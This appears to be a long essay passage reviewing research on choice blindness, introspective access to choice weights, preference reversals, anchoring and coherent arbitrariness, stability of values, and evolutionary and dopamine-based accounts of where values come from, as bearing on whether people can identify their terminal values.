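Few people have a stake in which stranger's face they prefer. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) ran the same kind of test on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news. A hidden paper slip then peeled away and reversed the wording of two statements. For example, someone who had given a 2 to the claim that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now saw that 2 beside the claim that the government should be permitted to do so, as if she had given the original claim an 8.

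The experimenter asked people to read out these answers and explain them. They immediately spotted about a third of the reversed principles and nearly half of the reversed issues. 69% of people accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. People noticed more reversals when their opinions were strong, but they still missed 31% of them when they had originally answered with a 1 or a 9. Those who described their moral convictions as strong did no better than anyone else, so people were not good judges of how firm their own convictions were.

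Accepting a reversed answer as one's own can affect what a person thinks later. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers on political issues, then asked for their opinions again later in the session and a week afterwards. Attitudes had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further among people who had also given arguments for those answers. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) used the method in three studies to manipulate religious attitudes.

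Someone who defends a reversed answer may still hold her old opinion and be wrong about what it is. Or she may have changed her mind when she saw the answer, in which case she reports her new opinion correctly and is wrong only in thinking that she held it all along. The lasting shifts fit the second account better, at least for some people. On that account, she can still know her present attitude by introspection, but she can't use the ease with which she defends a value as evidence that she already had it.

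### Noticing a swap and saying so

People may also notice that something is wrong and keep quiet, which researchers would miss if they counted only objections. Hall and colleagues did question people afterwards and tried to make corrections easy, but someone who has just defended a statement may be reluctant to admit doubting it.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for a sign of detection that doesn't depend on what people say. In two experiments, 64 participants in total chose between photographs on a computer. In eight of 30 rounds, the screen later showed the photograph they had rejected. An eye tracker recorded their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened in the swapped rounds whether or not they objected, and participants said afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them. Grassi and colleagues call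 this conclusive evidence that people detect more than they report.

That may be too strong. Once the experimenter has explained the trick, people may overstate how much they noticed, and someone's pupils could widen because they feel surprised without knowing why. Some of the comparisons also rest on very few people. In the first experiment, only 11 contributed swaps that they neither mentioned at the time nor identified later. Still, the two kinds of evidence agree, and a figure like 13% is better read as the share of swaps that people challenged than as the share they perceived.

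How willing people are to challenge a swap depends on whom they would be contradicting. In 2025, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, had 77 students justify their choices on a computer that offered "I chose the other card" as a possible answer. After the first of three swaps, two of the three groups saw a fake error message. An actor playing the experimenter then fixed the supposed error, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills.

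| Experimenter | First swap, before the error | Second swap | Third swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed competent | 15% reported it | 11% | 15% |
| Seemed incompetent | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| No error message | 13% | 13% | 29% |

Seeing the experimenter struggle made students far more likely to report the next swap, though by the third swap the groups no longer differed reliably. Perhaps they had noticed earlier swaps but deferred to him, or perhaps they now looked more carefully. Either way, trust in the set-up had kept them from reporting some of what they could. *Depolarizing American voters*, a 2020 study of political opinions, fits this pattern. Participants corrected 12% of the altered answers when a magic trick changed a paper survey, and 41% in a second experiment, when a computer made the changes. The experiments differed in other ways too, but part of the difference may be that people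 know computers malfunction and don't expect answers on paper to change.

Better questioning might also help. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues combined the face task with a guided interview. The interviewer helped participants recall the moment of choosing and describe step by step what they had looked at, felt and done, instead of asking them to justify the result. Marchant and colleagues give the detection rates as 80% with the interview and 33% without it. This suggests that some of the ignorance found in the sceptical studies, which mostly asked untrained people for quick explanations, came from how the researchers asked.

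But the interview also let participants rehearse their memory of the face they had chosen, which would make a different one easier to spot. A woman may correctly remember choosing the face on the left and looking first at its eyes, and still be wrong that the eyes attracted her.

### Preferences and values that are hard to explain

Asking people for the reasons behind a preference can change the preference. In 1993, Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Some posters were reproductions of well-known paintings and others were humorous. Before choosing, one group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other group wrote about something unrelated. The students who had given reasons were more likely to take a humorous poster. About three weeks later, they were also less satisfied with their choice.

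Wilson's explanation is that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. It is easy to say what is funny about a captioned photograph, and hard to say what is appealing about a Monet. The students took the reasons they could state as a guide to what they liked, and chose accordingly, but the effect on their liking wore off. One could object that jokes simply wear thin faster than paintings. Even so, giving reasons had led students to posters that they enjoyed less. This is bad news for anyone who looks for her terminal values by asking herself why she wants things, because she may come to favour ends that are easy to name. (Preferences also shift with the form of a question that doesn't ask for reasons at all, which raises the doubt whether there was a settled preference to report.)

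People may also have values that they can't explain. In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described interviews about a story in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret, enjoy it and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many then abandoned their reasons but kept their verdict, saying they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. Haidt took it as a sign that moral judgements come from quick intuitions and that people usually find the reasons afterwards.

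In 2015, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman re-examined the story. They asked participants whether they believed its assurances, and many did not. Someone who doubts that a brother and sister could have sex without harming their relationship has a good reason to condemn it, even if an interviewer keeps telling her that the reason doesn't apply. Other participants held that incest violates a moral norm whatever its consequences. When the researchers counted both kinds of reason, hardly any participants condemned the act without one.

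This is a strong reply to the original interviews, but it may not persuade a participant who cites harm. In 2020, Cillian McHugh and colleagues asked whether people applied such reasons consistently. Many who condemned Julie and Mark because harm was possible did not condemn other risky activities, such as contact sports, for the same reason. They might have answered that the risks differ, for example because boxers openly accept theirs. Still, endorsing a reason when a researcher offers it is weaker evidence than using it unprompted.

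A person who values something for its own sake has no further reason to give. Hume's man who exercised for his health could not say why he hated pain, but that is no reason to doubt that he hated it. An interview participant who says "it's just wrong" might have reached something she cares about for its own sake, such as keeping family relationships free of sex. She might also be feeling disgust that she would reject if she thought it over, or relying on a rule whose purpose she has forgotten. She would run out of reasons in all three cases, so the experiment does not show that people hold values they cannot state, and running out of reasons is not enough to identify a terminal value.

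### Whether people interpret themselves

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has built a general theory on findings like these, most fully in his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*. He argues that people learn about their own thoughts with the same mental faculty they use to understand other people. This faculty has access to what a person sees, hears and feels, including mental images and the sentences she says silently to herself. It has no direct access to her beliefs, decisions or intentions, so she has to infer them. When a woman says to herself "I must ring my brother", she interprets the sentence as a decision, much as she would if a friend had said it aloud. She does this so quickly that it seems to her that she simply knows what she has decided.

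One objection is that people might introspect most of the time and fall back on interpretation only when introspection fails, which would explain the mistakes in the experiments without making interpretation universal. Carruthers replies that people would then presumably be able to tell when they were introspecting and when they were guessing, and they don't seem able to. The raters' failure to find any difference between true and false explanations of faces supports him. But his reply isn't decisive, because a process can fail without warning and still work well most of the time, as memory does.

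Carruthers's theory leaves feelings and inner speech as relatively secure evidence. Eric Schwitzgebel disputes that evidence too, in his 2008 essay *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*. He thinks that people who look inward without special training or controls make large mistakes even about their current conscious experience. For example, many people believe that they see a wide scene in clear detail, but if they look straight ahead and slowly move a playing card from the edge of their vision towards the centre, it has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can tell which card it is. People who are asked what an emotion feels like, such as whether it is located in the body, often become unsure or contradict one another. Schwitzgebel suspects that introspection owes its good reputation to easy examples such as severe pain.

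The card shows that people are wrong about how much detail they can pick up, but one could argue that their experience is still as rich as they say. Disagreement about emotions shows that somebody is mistaken only if the people who disagree have similar experiences. Even so, these doubts about introspection matter for tests of terminal value that depend on a faint feeling. A person who imagines a universe containing nothing but honesty, and tries to sense whether it seems good to her, is looking for a feeling much fainter than severe pain.

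### Reporting the weights behind a choice

The best evidence that people do know how they choose comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Many everyday choices involve weighing several features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. A standard model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

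value of an option = Σ weight of a feature × the option's score on that feature

Suppose a renter weights size at 0.75 and the kitchen at 0.2. One home scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so it is worth 0.415 to her. Another scores 0.3 and 0.9 and is worth 0.405, so she narrowly prefers the first. If she counted both features equally, the totals would be 0.7 and 1.2, and she would take the second. To describe her choice correctly, she has to know both her weights and how she combines them.

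Older studies assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts, which people could combine. A person might consider only one feature, give equal weight to every feature she cares about, or note which option is better on each feature and ignore by how much. The full weighted sum was the best fit for only 40% of participants.

Each participant made 100 choices between options described by nine features. In two studies they chose between imaginary homes, and in a third between real films, knowing that they would have to watch the trailer of one they picked. Afterwards they reported how much each feature had mattered and whether they had used each shortcut. The researchers estimated each participant's weights and method from the choices and compared these estimates with the reports. A correlation of 1 would mean that a participant's reported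 weights rose and fell exactly in line with the estimated ones, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for an observer's reports | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
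| People who described their method fully correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have described the method correctly about 17% of the time. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44, and none predicted one above 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic and so the least accurate. But the experts predicted almost exactly how few people would describe their method correctly.

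The comparison with observers in the table addresses Nisbett and Wilson's main complaint about earlier work of this type. Clinicians and stockbrokers could partly report the weights behind their judgements, but perhaps only because they remembered their training. Nisbett and Wilson wanted researchers to check whether a person's report about herself was any better than what she would have said about somebody else. In the new studies, each observer saw all the choices of one original participant and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The original participants described their own weights and methods more accurately than the observers did, even though they received no such bonus.

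Morris and colleagues found little sign that participants were drawing on another kind of private knowledge, such as a long-held belief that they hate small homes. People with experience of choosing homes or films did not report more accurately, and observers did no better when they resembled the original participant in traits such as age and race. Carruthers could still attribute the participants' advantage over observers to interpretation. A renter who repeatedly thought "too much traffic" while choosing can remember those words and interpret them, but no observer heard them. She would still know something about her choices that others don't. The experiment makes it hard to maintain that people have no insight into their own choices, but it can't settle how they gain it.

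The researchers made accurate reporting easier by telling participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose and by asking for reports soon afterwards. They also listed every feature in a table, which people choosing a real home don't have. Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who scored highly on questionnaires about self-insight were not reliably more accurate. Farber (2026), in a student thesis on food choice, found much lower accuracy. Only 12.9% of 471 people named the feature that their choices suggested was most important to them, while picking at random from nine features would give about 11%. But those participants made only 27 choices each. Morris and colleagues had concluded from simulations that they needed about 100 to measure one person's weights accurately, so part of the mismatch in the food study may come from poor estimates of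 the weights people actually used.

These findings are compatible with the stocking study. The renters reported on features they had read about and considered relevant. Nobody asked them whether the order of the features had swayed them. A person may know quite precisely how much she cared about the kitchen without realizing that she favoured whichever home she read about last.

### From a weight to an end

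Suppose a renter reports that she gives quiet a weight of 0.5 when she compares homes, and 100 of her choices confirm it. Her report is correct, but she may want quiet because she sleeps badly, because she works from home or because she loves silence. All three reasons would lead to the same choices and the same weight, because the weight doesn't separate quiet's terminal value from its value as a means to something else.

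She could try to separate them by adding sleep to the list. If she now chooses between homes that differ in both traffic noise and how well she would sleep there, her weight for quiet might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. She would have learned that most of her concern for quiet was a concern for sleep. The remaining 0.1 might be a love of quiet for its own sake, or it might come from something missing from the list, such as being able to hear her child in the next room. If the weight never fell as she added features, that would be some evidence of a terminal value, but weak evidence if the list still left out relevant features. She would also have to test her concern for sleep in the same way, since she may want sleep only for what it lets her do the next day.

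The later steps take her further from what the experiments have tested. Morris's participants described choices they had just made, whereas she would have to say what she would choose in a world where quiet had no effect on her sleep, work or family. People who heard about Latané and Darley's experiments predicted that other witnesses wouldn't affect whether they themselves helped, and even that simpler prediction was probably wrong. Honesty and friendship are harder still, because nobody can put them in a table as separate features with their consequences removed. Morris and colleagues also warn that people may not want to know, or to admit, what influences their social choices.

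The renter might do better to spend a month in a soundproofed room on a busy street. If she sleeps well and no longer minds the traffic, she will have reason to doubt that she wanted a quiet street for its own sake. Even then, she could have valued the quiet for its own sake when she moved in and stopped caring about it as she grew used to the traffic.

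## Whether values are stored or built when asked for

A landlord asks a renter how much extra she would pay each month to live on a quiet street. She has never put a price on quiet, but she says £80. Psychologists and economists disagree about where a figure like this comes from.

Her mind may already have held a definite value for quiet compared with money, which she consulted. If so, she should reveal about the same value if the landlord instead offers her a choice between two flats. Any inconsistencies should be random slips that don't favour one kind of answer over another.

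She might instead have a definite value that she will only discover through experience. Her early answers may then be erratic and easy to influence, but they should settle as she lives in different places. Two renters with the same tastes should end up with the same figure even if they began with different guesses.

Or she may have had no figure until the landlord asked, and put one together from whatever came to mind, such as the last rent she saw advertised. In that case, her answers should shift predictably with the form of the question. Practice might make her answers consistent with one another, but two renters who started from different guesses could still end up with different figures. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes existing preferences and constructed ones as opposite extremes. It reports that most researchers take a middle view, in which people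 construct their preferences when something is new to them.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested whether people value a bet in the same way when they choose it as when they price it. They used pairs of bets like this one:

| | If it wins | If it loses | Expected value |
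|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | $4, with a chance of 0.99 | −$1, with a chance of 0.01 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | $16, with a chance of 0.33 | −$2, with a chance of 0.67 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of them gave the riskier bet a higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

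Suppose a student chooses the safer of two bets, then prices it at $3.90 and the riskier one at $5. If her prices are accurate, the riskier bet is worth exactly $5 to her and the safer one exactly $3.90. Because she prefers $5 to $3.90, she must also prefer the riskier bet, so no single ranking fits both her prices and her choice.

Two further experiments asked for buying prices instead of selling prices, and had people play the bets for money.

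| | Imaginary bets, selling prices | Imaginary bets, buying prices | Real bets, selling prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| After choosing the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| After choosing the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 6% | 27% | 11% |

Careless answers can't explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which every student has a true preference but sometimes misreports it, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295 to fit the answers in the first experiment, but it can't exceed 0.25. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but one kind made up 42.5% of all the answers and the other 3.1%. Students also reported equally strong preferences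 for the choices they later reversed and the ones they didn't, so they weren't indifferent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people process a bet differently when they price it than when they choose between two bets. Someone setting a price starts from the amount she could win, because it is already in dollars, and lowers it too little to account for the chance of losing. This hardly affects the safer bet, whose prize is close to its expected value, but it inflates the price of the riskier one. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. The buying-price experiment, which used 49 pairs, supports this account. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more students priced the riskier bet above the safer one (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). Differences in the amount they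 could lose strongly affected their choices but not their prices.

The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and urged them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter explained how he could exploit them. He could sell the student in the example the riskier bet for $5, exchange it for the safer bet, which she would rather play, and then buy the safer bet back for $3.90. He would keep $1.10 and could start again. The other two students insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt. The nine who changed an answer may have been correcting a mistake about a value they already had, or they may have made up a consistent answer because the experimenter was pressing them for one.

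Preference reversals have been hard to eliminate. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, even with bets that lose money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", according to the abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). The reversals still occurred, and seemed to become more common when students had real money at stake, although economists have since questioned the measure behind the latter result.

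This is strong evidence that people don't store a price for each bet, but weaker evidence about terminal values, because a bet is only a means to money. A student could know exactly what each dollar is worth to her and still struggle to work out what a one-in-three chance of $16 is worth. A better test would use something that people like or dislike in itself.

### Prices that follow an irrelevant number

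*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported six experiments on ordinary products and unpleasant noises. Armstrong and Mindermann cited the first as an example of a bias. In it, 55 business students looked at six products. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could become binding.

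| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as students with low ones. Yet both groups offered roughly twice as much for the keyboard as for the trackball, and about a third more for the rare wine than for the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

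They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman whose number ends in 25 would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Her range doesn't determine whether she should buy the average wine at $25, but she has to answer, and she happens to say yes. The rare wine must then be worth more than $25 to her too, so the highest prices she names for both wines have to be above $25. If she had said no, her price for the average wine would have been below $25. Her later answers form an orderly pattern because she remembers the first one and stays consistent with it. An observer who used Savage's method to infer her values from her later choices might find that those choices obey all the axioms and still learn little about what she valued beforehand.

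The noise experiments bear on whether experience reveals a value people already had. After hearing a shrill 30-second sound, some participants said whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others said whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, they then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer, but the gap between the groups didn't shrink, even though everyone knew what the sound was like. When other participants competed in auctions, bids within each small market moved closer together, but the markets that had started with a high number stayed well above those that had started with a low one.

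This fits better with people constructing their values than with people discovering them, though nine rounds may be too few for them to discover much. Someone who asks for 60 cents and receives 70 gets no chance to learn that she would have been content with 40.

In an experiment with longer sounds and higher payments, people who priced the ten-minute sound first asked for $5.16 on average, while those who had already priced two shorter sounds asked for $7.15. They had apparently anchored on their own earlier answers. Afterwards, everyone ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. Neither the social security number nor the order of the sounds affected where they put it. The starting number had changed how much money they wanted for enduring the noise but, judging by the ranking, not how much they disliked it compared with other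 things.

*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by the same three researchers, goes further, reporting studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. That is believable for an experience with both good and bad sides, like the fence-painting that Tom Sawyer passed off as a treat, but would be much harder to believe of severe pain.

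### Weaker effects in later studies

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the product experiment in a laboratory with computer-generated random numbers (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*). Among 79 students naming selling prices, the correlations between the number and the price ranged from −0.108 to 0.207 across six products, compared with 0.319 to 0.516 in the original experiment. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in prices that a straight-line relationship with the number can account for, so the largest share fell from about 27% to about 4%. Students with the highest numbers asked for an average of $47.28 for a keyboard, and those with the lowest asked for $38.85.

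The students in the original study had named buying prices, so Fudenberg and colleagues tried those next, with no more success. The fifth of participants with the highest anchor numbers offered slightly less for the keyboard than the fifth with the lowest. They found no anchoring at all when people priced simple lotteries. They had changed some of the products and explained the pricing procedure differently, and they grant that these changes might explain the different results. If so, the original effect is less general than it appeared.

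Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in their 2014 paper *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and also found a much weaker effect. They used Bayes' theorem to show why a surprising first result deserves caution. Suppose that one in ten of the surprising effects that researchers look for is real, that a study detects a real effect 80% of the time, and that it reports a false one 5% of the time. The probability that a newly reported effect is real is then

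0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

A successful replication of the same quality would raise this to about 0.97, and a failed one would lower it to about 0.27.

The largest summary of this research is *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a meta-analysis of 53 studies. It found a moderate effect overall, smaller than early studies had reported. Paying people for accurate answers made no discernible difference. Anchors that weren't random had a stronger influence, but some of that influence may be sensible. A seller's price may tell a buyer something about the product, so responding to it doesn't show that she lacked a value of her own. Social security numbers are a cleaner test because they carry no such information.

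Ariely and colleagues concluded that their students did not have, or could not retrieve, personal values for ordinary products. The later studies make that hard to accept as a general claim. We would expect a modest pull towards a random number from someone who has stored a narrow range for a product's value but not a precise price.

### Discovered preferences and constant tastes

Plott, who had helped to show that preference reversals survive real incentives, later gave the best-known defence of the view that people discover their preferences. According to his discovered preference hypothesis of 1996, people first respond to an unfamiliar task impulsively and with little foresight. As they practise with real consequences and feedback, their choices come to reflect stable underlying preferences. At a later stage, they also consider how rational other people are. On this view, most experiments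 on preference construction observe people at the first stage.

Preference reversals provide some support. Collins and James (2015) say that reversals persisted despite the changes Grether and Plott made, but that James Cox and Grether made them less common in 1996. Some experiments with repetition and feedback have also removed the tendency for reversals to go mostly in one direction, so that the remaining ones go both ways about equally, as random errors would.

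However, repetition can make people's choices consistent without revealing values they already had. In the noise auctions, bidders drew closer to the others in their own market, all of whom had seen the same arbitrary number. People who learn to bid consistently by watching the market price end up with orderly preferences, but a different market would have taught them different ones. To support Plott, a study has to show that people who start with different valuations end up with the same ones. Even a failure to converge might not refute him, since he could always say that they needed more practice.

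In a 1977 article, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists should treat tastes as constant over time and much the same for everybody. When behaviour changes, they argued, economists should look for a change in prices, incomes or skills.

In their music example, a listener ultimately wants the appreciation of music, which she produces from her time and her ability to follow what she hears. Suppose a beginner gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening. After a year of concerts she gets three, so each unit takes her 20 minutes. She listens more because appreciation now takes less time to produce. Her desire for it hasn't changed, even though she seems to have acquired a new taste.

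This could explain some apparent changes in terminal values. The man who learned to like stylish suits while shopping for interviews may have become better at noticing cut and cloth. But Stigler and Becker recommended assuming constant tastes as a way of doing research, and did not claim to have observed them. An economist with enough freedom to posit hidden skills could fit almost any change in behaviour. The proposal also explains little about anchoring and reversals, since a social security number doesn't change anyone's income or skills, and an hour between two tasks is too short to learn much about bets.

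### Values that last for years

The best evidence of stability comes from studies of values broader than how much someone values a keyboard. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed questionnaires that measure ten such values, including security, achievement, benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) and self-direction. In one version, respondents rate how important various things are as guiding principles in their lives. In another, they read descriptions of people, each a sentence or two long, and rate how much they resemble each person.

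Researchers have given these questionnaires to the same people again weeks to years later. For example, Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed New Zealand adults for three years, and Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed young Italian adults for eight. Such studies have generally found moderate to high correlations between earlier and later scores. People who scored higher than others on achievement in the first survey tended to do so in the last one too.

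The raw correlations probably understate how stable the values are, because any questionnaire score contains some noise. Suppose scores at two times correlate at 0.6, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75 both times, meaning that three quarters of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. The estimated correlation between the underlying values is 0.6 / 0.75, or 0.8. But these correlations measure only whether people keep their positions relative to one another. If everyone came to care less about achievement by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1.

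Such stability fits well with the view that people store their values, but someone who built her answer afresh each time would also repeat herself if she considered the same things. A woman who rates benevolence by thinking of her children will probably think of them again three years later, when she answers the same questions in the same format. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students were very consistent when they were only setting prices, and 70% of them never priced a safer bet above the riskier one in its pair. They contradicted themselves only when the task changed. A stronger test would check whether people also rank their values in the same order when researchers ask about them in quite different ways.

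Still, these broad values are much harder to attribute to passing features of a situation than a price that someone names in a laboratory. If a person builds them anew each time, she must build them from something that lasts, such as her memories, habits and feelings. (As with Rokeach's rankings, the scores don't show which of these values are terminal.)

### A ranking without exchange rates

A person's broad values could be stable even though she constructs the trade-offs between them. The participants in the noise experiment kept their ranking of annoyances while the price they put on the noise varied. Something similar could happen with larger matters. Suppose a woman has said for years that helping others matters more to her than achievement. She now has to choose between a teaching post, which scores 8 for helping others and 4 for achievement, and a research post, which scores 6 and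 9. If w is the weight she gives to helping others, then

value of a post = w × helping others + (1 − w) × achievement

Her ranking requires only that w be above 0.5. With a weight of 0.55, the research post is worth 7.35 and the teaching post 6.2. With a weight of 0.8, they are worth 6.6 and 7.2. They are worth the same at 5/7, or about 0.71. She could therefore be completely reliable about which value comes first and still have nothing in her mind that settles which job to take. She may give helping others more weight just after visiting a school than just after reading about a scientific prize.

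People do sometimes have definite weights, like the ones Morris's participants reported for homes. But those participants made all their choices in a row, using the same list of features. They may have already had their weights, or they may have settled on them in the first few choices and then applied them consistently, as we would expect from coherent arbitrariness. To find out which, researchers would have to vary what people see first and check whether their weights change.

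Values without definite trade-offs can amount to a collection of utility functions, but not to the single one the ideal agent needs, because a single function ranks every pair of options. If the woman's values rule out only weights below 0.55 and above 0.8, every weight from 0.55 to 0.8 describes her equally well. She prefers one job to another when it ranks higher under all these weights. If each job ranks higher under some of them, she has no preference between the two yet.

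She isn't exactly indifferent between the two posts either. If she were, any small improvement to one, such as an extra day of holiday, should decide the matter. Suppose the improvement adds 0.1 to the value of the research post. At a weight of 0.8, the teaching post still scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.7, and at 0.55 the research post still scores much higher. Her values leave the choice as open as before, and many people facing two very different careers would also find that an extra day of holiday doesn't help them decide.

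Once she decides, her choice can become a precedent. If she takes the research post, consistency will push her towards weights below 0.71 when similar choices come up. After several such choices, her behaviour might fit one narrow range of weights, and an observer could describe it accurately with a single utility function. She might describe herself the same way, saying that achievement had always mattered to her nearly as much as helping people. Achievement may matter that much to her now, but before she chose the research post, there may have been no fact about which side of 0.71 her weight was on.

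## What evolved origins show about priors and values

People don't have to construct their dislike of pain, though they may have to construct the weight they give to achievement when choosing between careers. Babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one long before they can say what they value. If natural selection built some likes, dislikes and expectations into people, these could be the terminal values and core priors that are so hard to find by other means. Knowing where they came from might also help a person judge how far to trust them.

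### Reproduction as a cause and as a goal

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that organisms need not be trying to reproduce, even though selection spreads the traits that leave the most descendants. The selection that shaped a person's genes took place before she was conceived, in environments that may have been quite unlike hers. If her behaviour helps her to reproduce today, that is because the mechanisms behind it worked in the past and the present happens to be similar in the relevant ways. Those mechanisms need not represent reproduction at all. Some biologists have nevertheless treated behaviour as an attempt to maximize reproduction in present circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides think people easily mistake the "goal" of evolution for a goal of the organism because selection and planning both involve feedback.

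If taste buds maximized reproduction, for example, someone who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. Real taste buds still respond much as they did when calories were harder to get. A woman who loves cheeseburgers may not be pursuing descendants at all, so her taste doesn't show that she is pursuing them badly. Some people do want descendants for their own sake, but evolutionary theory gives them no more reason to want this than it gives anyone else.

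Selection could still have built in preferences of other kinds. An animal has one body and many uses for it, each with its own gains and losses in food, water, safety and time. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, argues that an animal allocates its efforts better if its brain ranks the available actions on a common scale, which he calls utility. He thinks such rankings may even have evolved before beliefs, since some computer programs learn by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation without any model of the world, though he notes that these programs often receive a tidy, ready-made description of their situation. By his account, even "incomplete and noisy" preferences are useful, so we should expect to find something like utilities in the brain, but not the complete and consistent set that the ideal agent has.

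### Which part of the system holds the value

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes how some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease can change what patients want. The drugs directly stimulate receptors for dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use for signalling. At least 15% of patients on these drugs, especially at high doses, begin to gamble, shop or pursue hobbies compulsively. The compulsions typically decline when the dose is reduced.

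One such patient might gamble every night without enjoying it and say he wants to keep his savings for his daughter. His terminal value might be what selection favoured, what his brain's reward signal responds to, what gives him pleasure, or the aim he endorses. We can set aside what selection favoured, since he may not care about leaving any descendants besides his daughter.

The reward signal is a more plausible candidate, because it helps to determine what he pursues. As Spurrett recounts, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported in 1997 that the activity of dopamine neurons made little sense as a measure of pleasure or reward, but fitted a prediction error:

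error = reward received − reward expected

Suppose juice is worth 10 units to an animal that at first expects none, and each time it gets juice, its expectation moves halfway towards what it received. The first four prediction errors, the differences between what it received and what it expected, are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. This error signal shrinks while the juice is still worth 10 units, so it can't be measuring how good the juice is. The signal changes what the animal will pursue later. An animal trained this way comes to want juice, and we don't need to suppose that it wanted the signal.

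That leaves open where the 10 came from. An engineer writes down what counts as reward in a computer program, but nobody does this for an animal. In their 2019 article *Where Does Value Come From?*, Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield suggest that animals track several internal states, compare them with desired levels, and value whatever brings them closer to those levels. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 3 short of water. In a simple version of this idea, its distance from its targets is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Two units of food would cut the distance to about 3.6, so they are worth 1.4 to the animal. Two units of water would cut it to about 4.1, so they are worth 0.9. Once the animal has eaten enough to reach its target for food, more food is worth nothing to it.

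Berridge describes rats whose behaviour fits this picture. They had learned to avoid a lever that signalled a disgustingly salty solution. When their bodies were short of salt for the first time, the same lever immediately attracted them. The desired levels help explain what an animal wants, but that doesn't make them its terminal values. A thirsty walker wants water, and may know nothing about the balance of salts in her blood. The account also needs an explanation of what sets the target when someone wants to finish a novel.

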